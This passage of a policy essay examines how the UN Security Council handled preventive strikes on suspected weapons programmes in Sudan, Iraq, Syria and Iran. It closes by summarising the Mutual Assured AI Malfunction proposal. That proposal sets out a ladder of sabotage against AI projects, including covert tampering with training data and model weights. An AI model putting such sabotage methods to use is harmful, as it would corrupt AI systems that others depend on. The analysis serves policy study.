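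The factory's owner, Salah Idris, hired an American chemist, whose samples from the site showed no trace of EMPTA. The American government had frozen Idris's bank accounts but released the money in 1999 after he sued. The 9/11 Commission reported that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment, although senior officials who had backed the strike still defended it. The strike was probably mistaken, but it destroyed much of the evidence that could have settled the question.

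The United States paid no compensation, and American courts dismissed a lawsuit by the factory's owners. However, a White House official told Thompson that the strike had strained relations with many countries and made those relations "more difficult to manage". The commission thought that doubts about al-Shifa had probably made American leaders more cautious about later attacks on bin Laden. If so, the credibility lost by striking on weak evidence discouraged later strikes, including some based on better evidence.

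### Iraq, 2002–03

UN inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, so for almost four years governments had to judge its programmes from outside. In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear programme. President Bush had already asked the UN to act, and the Council's members then negotiated for eight weeks.

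On 8 November 2002 all fifteen members of the Security Council, including Syria, voted for Resolution 1441. They declared Iraq in "material breach" of its disarmament obligations and gave it a "final opportunity to comply". Iraq had thirty days to declare all its weapons programmes and had to give inspectors immediate access to any site the inspectors chose. False declarations combined with a failure to co-operate would be a further breach. The inspectors would report any such failure, and the Council would then meet to "consider the situation". The Council warned Iraq of "serious consequences" but did not use the phrase "all necessary means".

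Governments with opposing aims could vote for this text because it did not specify what would follow the meeting. France and Russia thought the Council would have to take a new decision before anyone attacked, while the United States thought the Council only had to discuss the matter. Monjaury argues in *UNSC legitimacy as a tool for misdirection* that the United States misled the other members. It assured them that Iraqi non-compliance would not lead automatically to force, while telling Americans that it was prepared to go to war.

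The American ambassador, John Negroponte, told the Council that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers". But he also said that the resolution would not prevent any member from acting against Iraq if the Council failed to act decisively. The other members therefore had some warning. They may have voted for the text anyway because they hoped inspectors in Iraq would make a war harder to start.

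Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002. Hans Blix led the UN teams looking for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and Mohamed ElBaradei led the IAEA's search for nuclear work. On 27 January 2003 Blix told the Council that Iraq was generally giving his teams prompt access to sites but did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. It had not, for example, accounted for 6,500 chemical bombs from the 1980s. ElBaradei had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and asked for a few more months.

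Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented his government's evidence to the Council on 5 February. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs, and described trucks that Iraq had supposedly fitted out as mobile germ-weapon laboratories. He cited four human sources for the trucks. The most important, codenamed Curveball, was an Iraqi defector in Germany, and German intelligence had refused to let American officers question him freely. Another was a defector whom the American Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled a fabricator. The four accounts seemed independent, and the Council had no means of checking any of the sources.

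The inspectors checked some of Powell's claims on the ground. They visited a site near Baghdad that Curveball had described and found no sign of germ-weapon work. A wall blocked the route he had said the trucks used. Blix told the Council on 14 February that the truck movements in one of Powell's photographs could just as easily have been routine. On 7 March ElBaradei reported that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. He also thought that aluminium tubes, which the United States believed were for enriching uranium, were probably for rockets. Iraq had meanwhile begun destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and Blix estimated that the remaining disarmament tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months".

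Britain, Spain and the United States had proposed a second resolution on 24 February, declaring that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. They later added a deadline of 17 March. Only Bulgaria openly joined them. France, Russia, China, Germany and Syria opposed the draft, and the other six members (Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan) would not commit themselves. Some of the six looked for a compromise to give the inspectors a few more weeks, but the United States would not accept a long delay.

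On 10 March President Chirac announced that France would vote against the draft in any circumstances. The sponsors blamed this threat when they withdrew their text on 17 March, but they had only four certain votes and needed nine. Their failure to persuade Chile and Mexico, both friendly to the United States, is more informative to an outsider than the prospect of a French veto. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began on 20 March. The United States and Britain argued that Iraq's breaches had revived the permission to use force that the Council gave in 1990.

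After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to look for the weapons. Unlike Blix's teams, it could interrogate Iraqi officials and read captured files. The table compares the group's findings, published in 2004, with what the inspectors had reported before they left.

| American claim before the war | Inspectors' reports by March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
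|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme | No evidence of this | Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 |
| The aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium | Probably for rockets | Most likely for rockets |
| Iraq had stocks of chemical weapons | No stocks found, but old ones unaccounted for | No militarily significant stocks; Iraq had destroyed most of its weapons in 1991 |
| Iraq had mobile germ-weapon laboratories | No evidence of them | No evidence of them |
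| Some missiles exceeded the permitted range | Confirmed, and Iraq was destroying them | Confirmed |

The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to keep the ability to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. The Bush administration cited this in its defence, but it had told the Council that Iraq already had the weapons.

The inspectors were therefore a good check on the evidence. Blix later recalled that his teams had visited dozens of sites on tips from intelligence agencies and had found something at only three, none of it a weapon of mass destruction. If one tip in four had been correct and inspectors would have recognised any weapons present, the chance of finding none at twenty sites would have been about 0.3%. The true chance is higher because Iraq could have moved its weapons before the inspectors arrived, but the results should still have made the American government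 less confident.

Defenders of the invasion can reply that Iraq co-operated only because an army was gathering on its border, and Blix accepted that the military pressure had helped. The inspectors could not prove that Iraq had destroyed every bomb for which it had no records, and even Blix privately suspected that Iraq was hiding something. The troops could not wait indefinitely. An inspection regime that needs the threat of invasion is hard to sustain, because each month of waiting is expensive for the state making the threat.

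That is a reason to limit the delay, but not to end the inspections after less than four months. Under the earlier rule for when to wait, if there was an even chance that Iraq was dangerous, attacking in March was better only if attacking later would have cost more than twice as much. A few more months would hardly have doubled the cost of the war. Iraq was also under an arms embargo, and the inspectors had found no nuclear programme that might produce a bomb in the meantime.

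The inspections did not restrain the decision to invade, because Resolution 1441 did not oblige any state to wait for the inspectors to finish. The United States treated every unanswered question as a further Iraqi breach, so the absence of weapons did not weaken its case. The Council had also not said how much evidence it would require or how long the inspectors would have, which made it easier to present the invasion as enforcement of its demands.

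The Council neither condemned the invasion nor approved it afterwards. On 22 May 2003, it voted fourteen to none to recognise the United States and Britain as occupying powers and give them control over the spending of Iraq's oil revenue. The invasion still had consequences for the two governments. Few others shared the financial burden, and American and British intelligence agencies lost much of their credibility. This loss of credibility affected the American response to the next suspected programme.

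### Al-Kibar, 2007

In April 2007 Israeli officials showed the White House photographs of a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert. American intelligence agencies had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, partly because they could not find a plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted to bomb it. Others in the administration preferred to expose the reactor and take the matter to the IAEA and the UN.

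Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, asked Bush to destroy the Syrian reactor. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* quotes Bush's memoir, which says the mission would have been easy but that bombing a sovereign country without warning "would create severe blowback". Bush told Olmert that he could not justify an attack unless US agencies confirmed a weapons programme. Olmert did not want to publicise the reactor, because Syria could then delay diplomacy until the reactor was running and dangerous to bomb.

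Israel destroyed the building in the early hours of 6 September 2007, without asking the Council for permission or reporting the strike as self-defence. It did not publicly admit responsibility until 2018. Syria complained to the UN that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but it did not ask the Council to condemn an attack on a reactor, because it denied having one. It then bulldozed the site. The Council passed no resolution. Fuhrmann notes that few leaders condemned Israel, which led some observers to think other governments secretly welcomed the strike.

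The silence over the 2007 strike may have had more to do with its secrecy than its merits. Neither Israel nor Syria wanted a public debate, so other governments could avoid taking a position. If Syria had demanded a vote, some members would probably have condemned Israel, as they had in 1981. But al-Kibar was also harder to defend diplomatically than Osirak, because Iraq had declared its reactor and allowed inspections, while Syria had not told the IAEA about al-Kibar.

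American officials did not share their evidence with the IAEA until April 2008. ElBaradei criticised Israel for bombing first and the United States for withholding the information. Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused to let them return. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The agency's Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which discussed the matter in July but took no action.

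The strike was probably not mistaken by the definition used here, because the reactor was of a type well suited to making plutonium and there was no sign that Syria planned to generate electricity with it. Whether it was unreasonable is less certain, because Israel and the United States disagreed about what the same evidence proved. The IAEA might have reached its conclusion sooner if it had seen the photographs while the reactor was still standing, but Israel would have had to accept the risk that Syria would use the time to finish the reactor.

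Israel faced almost no consequences for its 2007 strike on Syria, which had the strongest evidence behind it of the four attacks, and only slightly greater ones for Osirak. The Council did not penalise the United States for attacking al-Shifa or Iraq, where the evidence was weaker. Its formal responses therefore gave attackers very little reason to check their evidence. The informal consequences depended more on the quality of the evidence. The failure to find weapons in Iraq damaged American credibility and probably made Bush more cautious about Syria.

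### Strikes that never happened

Studying only these four attacks creates a selection problem, because all of them went ahead. Governments seldom announce that they dropped a plan for fear of the reaction, so cases in which deterrence failed are the easiest to study.

If 100 governments wanted to bomb a rival's plant and the expected reaction dissuaded 30 of them, someone who studied only the 70 attacks would conclude that refusal deters nobody. If 10 of the 30 left a record of their plans, someone who also studied abandoned plans would find 10 deterred governments out of 80, or about 13%, rather than the true 30%.

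*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) describes the same problem with American sanctions against nuclear programmes. The states that depend most on the United States fear its sanctions and tend not to start such programmes. Since the late 1970s, only isolated regimes have gone ahead, and sanctions seldom change their minds. Sanctions therefore look ineffective partly because they have deterred the states most sensitive to them.

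*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do either if they had fought the target before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of military retaliation and concern about international condemnation did not appear to make a difference. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that a state will accept serious consequences to stop a programme that it finds threatening enough.

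This is the best statistical evidence available, and it counts against the idea that fear of condemnation restrains a badly frightened state. It is weaker evidence about undecided states because most of the attacks took place during wars, when a state has little reason to expect that bombing a nuclear facility will bring much extra condemnation. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941, at Osirak and al-Kibar, and the period covered by their earlier study ends before al-Kibar.

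The researchers also cannot observe what leaders expected other governments to do, so any statistical test has to use a measurable substitute. A poor substitute may hide a real effect. Expected condemnation may matter most after a government has begun to consider a strike. A test that treats considered and completed attacks as the same outcome would hide that effect, because it would count a plan dropped for fear of condemnation the same as one carried out.

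Fuhrmann's own history of abandoned plans includes some evidence that the prospect of condemnation deters strikes. In the 1980s India considered a joint attack with Israel on Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, approved a plan, but India called it off at the last minute, partly because officials feared "the international community would condemn us". Fuhrmann gives condemnation as a reason in only one other case, Bush's refusal to bomb al-Kibar. He attributes the American decisions not to bomb nuclear sites in China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994 partly to the military consequences.

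Statements like these may exaggerate the effect of condemnation. A leader who feared losing a war might prefer to say he respected world opinion, and India also had reason to fear that a raid would start another war with Pakistan. The Security Council did not vote in either case. The records suggest that expected condemnation sometimes added to other reasons for holding back, but not that a formal refusal would have been enough to prevent a strike.

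States have also asked individual powers for help instead of going to the Council. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African nuclear plant. The American government did not respond favourably, and no attack took place. Israel's request to Bush in 2007 also failed, but Israel had a strong air force and a single target within range, so it could destroy the reactor on its own.

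Secret attacks are even harder to count. Doreen Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* compiles a dataset of preventive attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2023 and finds that they became more common over time. Assassination was the most frequent method, followed by air strikes, sabotage and cyber-attacks. If governments chose secret methods to avoid condemnation, the prospect of condemnation changed how they attacked but did not stop them. They may also have chosen secret methods because they were cheaper or less likely to start a war.

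Al-Kibar shows why deterring one government may not protect a target. Bush decided against bombing the reactor, partly because he feared a backlash, but Israel bombed it. If two governments decide independently and each has a 70% chance of being deterred, the chance that both are deterred is 49%.

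## The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In 2007 the American government refused Israel's request that it bomb a suspected reactor in Syria. In June 2025 it joined an Israeli bombing campaign against Iran's nuclear sites, and in February 2026 the two governments started a much larger war against Iran. They did not ask the Security Council for permission either time. The simplest interpretation is that the international check on force failed. Iran's government goes further and accuses the IAEA of giving the attackers an excuse. A more hopeful interpretation is that the attackers lost support and legal standing by acting without authorisation, which might deter others even though it did not stop them.

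### The IAEA Board's finding of 12 June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's thirty-five-member Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, under which the agency checks that no nuclear material goes into weapons. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted the resolution. According to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025), nineteen members voted for it, eleven abstained, and China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against.

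The finding was mostly about old sites. Inspectors had detected particles of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared, and Iran had not credibly explained them. The Board's resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), connected three of these places to a secret programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment from that programme at one of the three until 2018, and the agency did not know where it had gone.

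The Board also noted that Iran was rapidly accumulating highly enriched uranium, which no other state without nuclear weapons was producing. But it did not find that Iran was building a bomb. It held that the open questions fell "within the competence" of the Security Council, postponed deciding when to send the Council a formal report, and supported the ongoing talks between the United States and Iran.

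Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at its Fordow plant, DW reported. The same day, it declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA, whose inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, which made the visit impossible, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

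### Self-defence claims in June 2025

Israel defended its strikes at a Security Council meeting on 13 June 2025, as Völkerrechtsblog records, and wrote to the Council four days later. Just Security notes that Israel neither mentioned Article 51 nor expressly claimed a right of self-defence in this letter. The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. It cited Article 51, but Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) dates its letter to 27 June, five days after the strikes. In 1998 and 2001, it had reported its strikes to the Council on the day it launched them.

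In a letter published by the United Nations (2025), Iran replied that the right of self-defence exists "only if an armed attack occurs". The Council discussed Iran again on 24 June. The next day Iran's ambassador wrote to object to the United States' claims at that meeting, according to Eghtesad Online's *UNSC must reject US, Israel claim on preemptive self defense* (2025). The Council passed no resolution on the attacks.

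Israeli officials had called the danger from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes "existential and imminent". Few lawyers accepted that it was imminent, but some defended Israel's campaign on other grounds. Jeffrey Lovitky argued in the online journal Lawfare that it was lawful self-defence in response to Iran's missile attacks on Israel in April and October 2024. Kutty (2025), in *Rebutting the Case for Israel’s June 2025 Strikes as Lawful Self-Defense*, objected that allowing pauses of several months between an attack and the response blurs the line between self-defence and preventive war.

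Just Security quotes the lawyer Michael Schmitt and two colleagues, who thought the campaign failed the imminence test but could count as part of a war that Israel was already fighting on seven fronts. But this argument removes the imminence test for states already in conflict, which are the most likely to want a preventive strike.

### What inspectors and intelligence agencies knew about a bomb

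In March 2025 the American director of national intelligence testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme that Iran suspended in 2003. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* uses this testimony to argue that the later war was illegal. President Trump dismissed the testimony in June 2025 and said Iran had been very close to having a bomb.

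Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told CNN a few days after Israel's attack that the agency had no proof of "a systematic effort to move into a nuclear weapon" (*IAEA Chief Admits No Evidence of Iranian Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). In another interview, he said the agency's report "could hardly be a basis for military action" (News Sniffer, *UN watchdog report ‘hardly’ justification for attack on Iran*).

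Grossi's statements are consistent with the Board's finding. The agency had no proof that Iran was making a weapon, but it could not rule out that some material had gone into one. ThePrint's *‘No proof of effort by Iran to move toward nuclear weapon’* reported that Iran's embassy in India circulated the first point. Foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei complained that it had come "too late". According to The Jerusalem Post, he argued that Israel had used the Board's finding as a pretext and that Grossi had made the IAEA a "partner" in the war.

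The Board's finding probably did not cause the attack, though it may have made the attack easier to defend to people who read only the headline. The best evidence for Baghaei's charge is the timing, together with the American role. Israel attacked the day after the Board voted, and the United States, which had helped draft a resolution supporting its own talks with Iran, bombed Iran ten days after the vote. But a campaign the size of Israel's takes much longer than a day to prepare, so Israel must have planned it before the vote. Britain, France and Germany also drafted the resolution and did not join the bombing. The Board could have made its finding harder to misuse by adding a sentence on whether the agency had evidence of current weapons work.

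Whether the 2025 strikes were mistaken depends on what the attackers feared. The intelligence available at the time counts against a fear that Iran was already making a bomb, but they had better grounds for fearing that it could soon make one. Iran held about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, containing roughly 265 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kg of that isotope in highly enriched uranium as the approximate amount needed for one bomb, so Iran had enough for about ten if it enriched the material further.

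That stock was a strong reason for putting the case to the Council but a weaker one for attacking without doing so, because inspectors were still measuring it and could have reported if any went missing.

### The return of UN sanctions

The UN's main response in 2025 was to restore sanctions on Iran. In 2015 the Council had passed Resolution 2231, which endorsed an agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Under the resolution's "snapback" procedure, a party to the agreement could complain that Iran was seriously breaking it, and the UN's earlier sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so one member could prevent the Council from keeping them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure, and the sanctions returned in late September.

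Snapback is evidence that the permanent members can agree in advance to limit the effect of a later veto, as Buchanan and Keohane wanted them to do for reviews of preventive strikes. But it did not settle the dispute. Press TV's *Iran rejects politically motivated claims over nuclear program at UN Security Council* (2026) reports Iran's position that the Europeans had no right to use the procedure and that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Russia and China also rejected the restored sanctions. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that, because of the dispute, the Council had still not agreed by August 2026 on who would lead its committees that year.

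The sanctions were for breaches of the nuclear agreement, so they were not a judgement on who had been right to use force. Still, four months after the bombing began, the UN had penalised Iran but neither of the states that had attacked it, Israel and the United States.

### The 2026 war and the American letter

American and Iranian negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February 2026 and agreed to continue their talks. Two days later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei. They struck nuclear sites again, but also the government and the armed forces, and Trump called on Iranians to overthrow their rulers. The 2026 war was therefore only partly an attack on a weapons programme.

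The United States explained its legal position in a letter to the Council on 10 March, ten days after the war began. It described the attacks as "necessary and proportionate actions" in self-defence and in the collective self-defence of Israel (quoted in McBrien, 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC*). In its own letter, Israel cited Iran's declared aim of destroying Israel, its support for armed groups, its pursuit of nuclear weapons and its earlier missile attacks (quoted in Proto Thema, 2026).

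Brian Finucane, who had helped draft such letters for the American government, reviewed the American letter in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*. The table lists his main objections.

| American argument | Finucane's objection |
|---|---|
| The attack belonged to an armed conflict already under way in June 2025 | A ceasefire had ended that fighting. An existing conflict determines which rules apply to the fighting but gives no right to start it again |
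| The United States was defending Israel | It did not identify an armed attack by Iran on Israel |
| Iran acts through groups such as Hamas and the Houthis | It did not show that Iran was legally responsible for their attacks |
| Iran's conduct over several decades makes the threat imminent | Wrongs going back to 1979 create no right of self-defence in 2026 |
| The United States had exhausted peaceful measures | Omani mediators expected technical talks the following week |

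The argument from an existing conflict would have the widest consequences if governments accepted it. A state that had bombed a programme once could bomb it again years later without a new justification. Finucane compares it to Russia's position in 2022. Russia had been in an armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014, but that did not make its full-scale invasion lawful. Even Schmitt and his colleagues, who had been open to this kind of argument for June 2025, concluded before the 2026 war that no similar justification existed.

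The American view of imminence resembles the Bush administration's, but it relies on the adversary's record rather than a forecast. A long record of hostility is good evidence of what a government wants, but it does not show that an attack is imminent. Shortly before the war Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that Iran was "not enriching right now". The IAEA could not confirm this because it had lost access to the plants. Still, Rubio's statement is hard to reconcile with a claim that a nuclear threat was imminent.

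In its letter of 10 March, the United States still described its attack as self-defence against an imminent threat, and did not claim a right to use preventive force. The letter therefore does not support the Center for International Policy's argument that the Trump administration had abandoned "any pretense of legal compliance". Other governments can cite the position in the letter against the United States, as they can cite its 1981 vote against the Osirak raid. But the need to write such a letter does not seem to have restrained the decision to attack, since the United States sent it afterwards.

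### The votes of 11 March 2026

Iran retaliated against Israel and also fired missiles and drones at Arab states, including several that host American bases. On 11 March the Council adopted Resolution 2817, which Bahrain had introduced for the Gulf states and Jordan. Thirteen members voted for it, and China and Russia abstained. In the resolution, the Council condemned Iran's attacks on seven neighbouring states in "the strongest terms" and demanded that Iran stop, but did not mention the American and Israeli attack on Iran. According to AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026), Iran's ambassador called the resolution "a manifest injustice" against the main victim of aggression.

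The Council then voted on a Russian draft that urged "all parties" to stop fighting without naming any of them. Global Issues' *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails* reports four votes in favour, two against and nine abstentions. The United States voted against, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council resolution condemns Iran attacks on Gulf nations*. The draft fell five short of the nine votes it needed, so the US vote did not count as a veto.

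The vote on the Russian draft does not show that eleven members approved of the attack on Iran, because the draft did not criticise that attack. Latvia, which cast the other negative vote, said it agreed with the principles in the text but could not accept them from Russia, which was violating them every day. China abstained on Bahrain's resolution because it thought the text ignored the "root cause" of the war. Members were responding to the sponsors and to Iran's retaliation as much as to the use of force.

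The IAEA Board and the Security Council held at least six votes about Iran between June 2025 and September 2026.

| Date | Body | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | IAEA Board | Iran's breach of its safeguards agreement | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 11 March 2026 | Council | Iran's attacks on its neighbours | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| 11 March 2026 | Council | Russian call for all parties to stop | 4 | 2 | 9 |
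| 10 June 2026 | IAEA Board | Iran's refusal of access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | IAEA Board | Reporting Iran to the Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |
| 17 September 2026 | Council | Monitoring of the sanctions on Iran (vetoed) | 11 | 2 | 2 |

None of these texts condemned the attacks on Iran. In 1981 the United States could support a resolution condemning Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor because Israel had acted alone and the resolution imposed no penalty. In 2025 and 2026 the United States was one of the attackers and could veto any resolution against itself.

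The attackers could expect Russia or China to veto a request for authorisation, but this did not deter them, which is strong evidence that the check failed. According to Finucane, Trump reportedly came close to attacking in January 2026 but waited because Israel and American commanders were worried about their defences against retaliation. Finucane links the eventual timing to a chance to kill Khamenei. Trump did not ask Congress for authorisation either, unlike Obama over Syria in 2013.

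The two attacks provide little evidence about governments that are less powerful than the United States or have less powerful allies. They also do not show what effect a formal refusal would have had, especially if the attackers' own allies had voted against them.

### What the attackers lost

Finucane reports that Spain, and Britain at first, restricted military co-operation with the United States to avoid taking part in a war they considered illegal. Other European leaders refused to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz, an oil route that Iran had blocked. The Spanish and British restrictions are the best evidence that authorisation still had some value, because both governments cited the law and both had useful military co-operation to withhold.

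The loss was limited. Britain soon allowed the United States to use its bases for strikes that it considered defensive, and American aircraft could fly from carriers and bases in the Middle East. According to the Center for International Policy, Britain, France and Germany jointly called on Iran to negotiate and avoided describing the attack as unlawful, and Australia's prime minister supported the attack.

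Iran's retaliation probably kept the attackers from becoming more isolated. Saudi Arabia had closed its airspace to American and Israeli attacks on Iran, but Iran struck it too. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain later attacked Iran in return. JURIST reports that 135 countries co-sponsored Bahrain's resolution, the most for any draft in the Council's history. A target state that struck back only at its attackers might have received more of that support.

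The director of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned on 17 March, writing that Iran had "posed no imminent threat to our nation". The Pentagon estimated that the war had cost $48.3 billion by November 2026, and fuel prices rose around the world. The Republican Party lost control of Congress that month, and many observers partly blamed the war and its economic effects. But a war that the Council had authorised could also have closed the strait and raised fuel prices, so most of these losses cannot be attributed to the lack of authorisation.

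The sequence of events is also evidence against the idea that losing support and legal standing deters states from attacking. The United States and Israel attacked Iran without authorisation in June 2025, and eight months later they did so again on a much larger scale. Whatever they lost the first time, they judged that losing more was acceptable.

### What inspectors no longer know

Iran suspended co-operation with the IAEA in late June 2025, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks and fears for the safety of its sites, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran later admitted inspectors to undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones. The two sides agreed on a process for inspecting the bombed sites, but Iran cancelled it in November 2025 after the IAEA Board passed another resolution criticising Iran, according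 to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).

Grossi said that month that the strikes had "severely damaged" the programme and that Iran would need time to rebuild its industrial base. But he also said that Iran kept the knowledge and material to make "a few nuclear weapons", according to Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons* (2025). Inspectors had been able to count the machines that the bombing destroyed, but they could no longer find or measure the uranium that was left.

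Naharnet's *'Very strong' nuclear verification needed in Iran, IAEA head says* reports that in June 2026 Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the uranium was still near Isfahan. Before the attacks, the agency had been able to verify the uranium itself. On 10 June, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board regretted that inspectors had been unable to verify the declared stock for a year, and again postponed a report to the Council. A week later the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war, with an option to dilute the uranium. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July.

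Two days after that, Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's head of political affairs, warned the Council of a "lost continuity of knowledge" about Iran's programme, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Inspectors keep a running account of nuclear material, starting from the amount at their last visit and using seals, cameras and records to check what has happened since. After a long gap, they have to reconstruct the account from what Iran tells them and what they can measure, and they may never be sure that nothing is missing. The UN's summary of DiCarlo's warning dates the loss of continuity to the attacks of February 2026, but for the bombed sites it began in June 2025.

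The loss of monitoring gives Iran more reason to build a weapon secretly and its enemies more reason to strike without evidence. Debs and Monteiro's model predicts this when detection is too poor to deter a state from building weapons. Nobody knows how likely inspectors are to detect secret work in Iran now, but the chance is certainly lower than before the bombing. After the strike on Osirak, Iraq moved its nuclear work out of the inspectors' sight. Without access to the sites, nobody can rule out that Iran has done the same.

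The two sides disagree about who is responsible. On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years. *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (Liechtenstein, 2026) notes that the Board again cited Iran's failure to explain the uranium traces, and that new sanctions were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them. Baghaei replied that the American and Israeli attacks had caused any non-compliance. He is partly right, since inspectors lost access to the bombed sites because of the war. But Iran had been refusing to explain the traces since 2019, and it could have admitted inspectors during the months without fighting.

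The Council took up the Board's report on 27 October, although Russia disputed the legality of the meeting, according to Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026). At the meeting, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access. In a confidential report of 13 November, seen by Reuters, the IAEA said it still did not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant it had planned to inspect seventeen months earlier, or whether the plant held any nuclear material. At a Board meeting six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

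Iran's refusal is easier to understand given that co-operating with inspectors did not protect it in June 2025. Israel attacked on the day that inspectors were due at Isfahan, and the United States then struck even though Grossi had said he had no proof of a weapons effort. Iran may also be refusing because it has something to hide, and outsiders cannot tell these motives apart.

A council asked to authorise another strike now would have less evidence about Iran's programme than it had before the first strike. On 7 December 2026 the Security Council met to hear the latest report on inspections in Iran. Russia and China opposed holding the meeting, Pakistan and Somalia declined to support it, and Iran's envoy told reporters that the Council no longer had a legal basis to discuss the subject.

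## Who would authorise force against an AI project

Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium, but they knew what material to look for. A government that fears another country's AI project has no comparable material to measure and no international inspectorate to rely on. Some analysts nevertheless already discuss sabotaging or bombing such projects because they fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with superintelligence might dominate every other state, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.

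Two detailed plans for using force against AI projects appeared in 2025. In the first, rival states threaten to sabotage each other's projects, and no outside body approves or reviews the sabotage. The second is a proposed treaty that would let any member attack a dangerous project and have a council review the attack afterwards.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed using the threat of sabotage to deter governments from building superintelligence, without a body to authorise the sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that any great power would act to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because its own survival would be at risk whether or not the rival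 kept control of the result. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder:

1. Espionage: spies and hackers read a developer's messages and learn what it is building.
2. Covert sabotage: insiders or hackers tamper with the training data, or with the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), so that the finished system performs badly.
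3. Overt cyberattack: hackers visibly disable a data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. Physical attack: missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre or its power supply.
5. Broader hostilities: the attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Training often goes wrong without interference, so a developer may not realise that somebody has sabotaged it.

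Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states are already in this standoff and need only recognise it, "without lengthy treaty negotiations". They want governments to make it safer by explaining which actions would provoke which response, building large data centres far from cities, and agreeing not to bury or fortify them. The threat of sabotage would also give each side leverage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that check a rival's code and report only whether it complies. Later the rivals might install joint off-switches. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time for such measures and do not expect it to last for decades.

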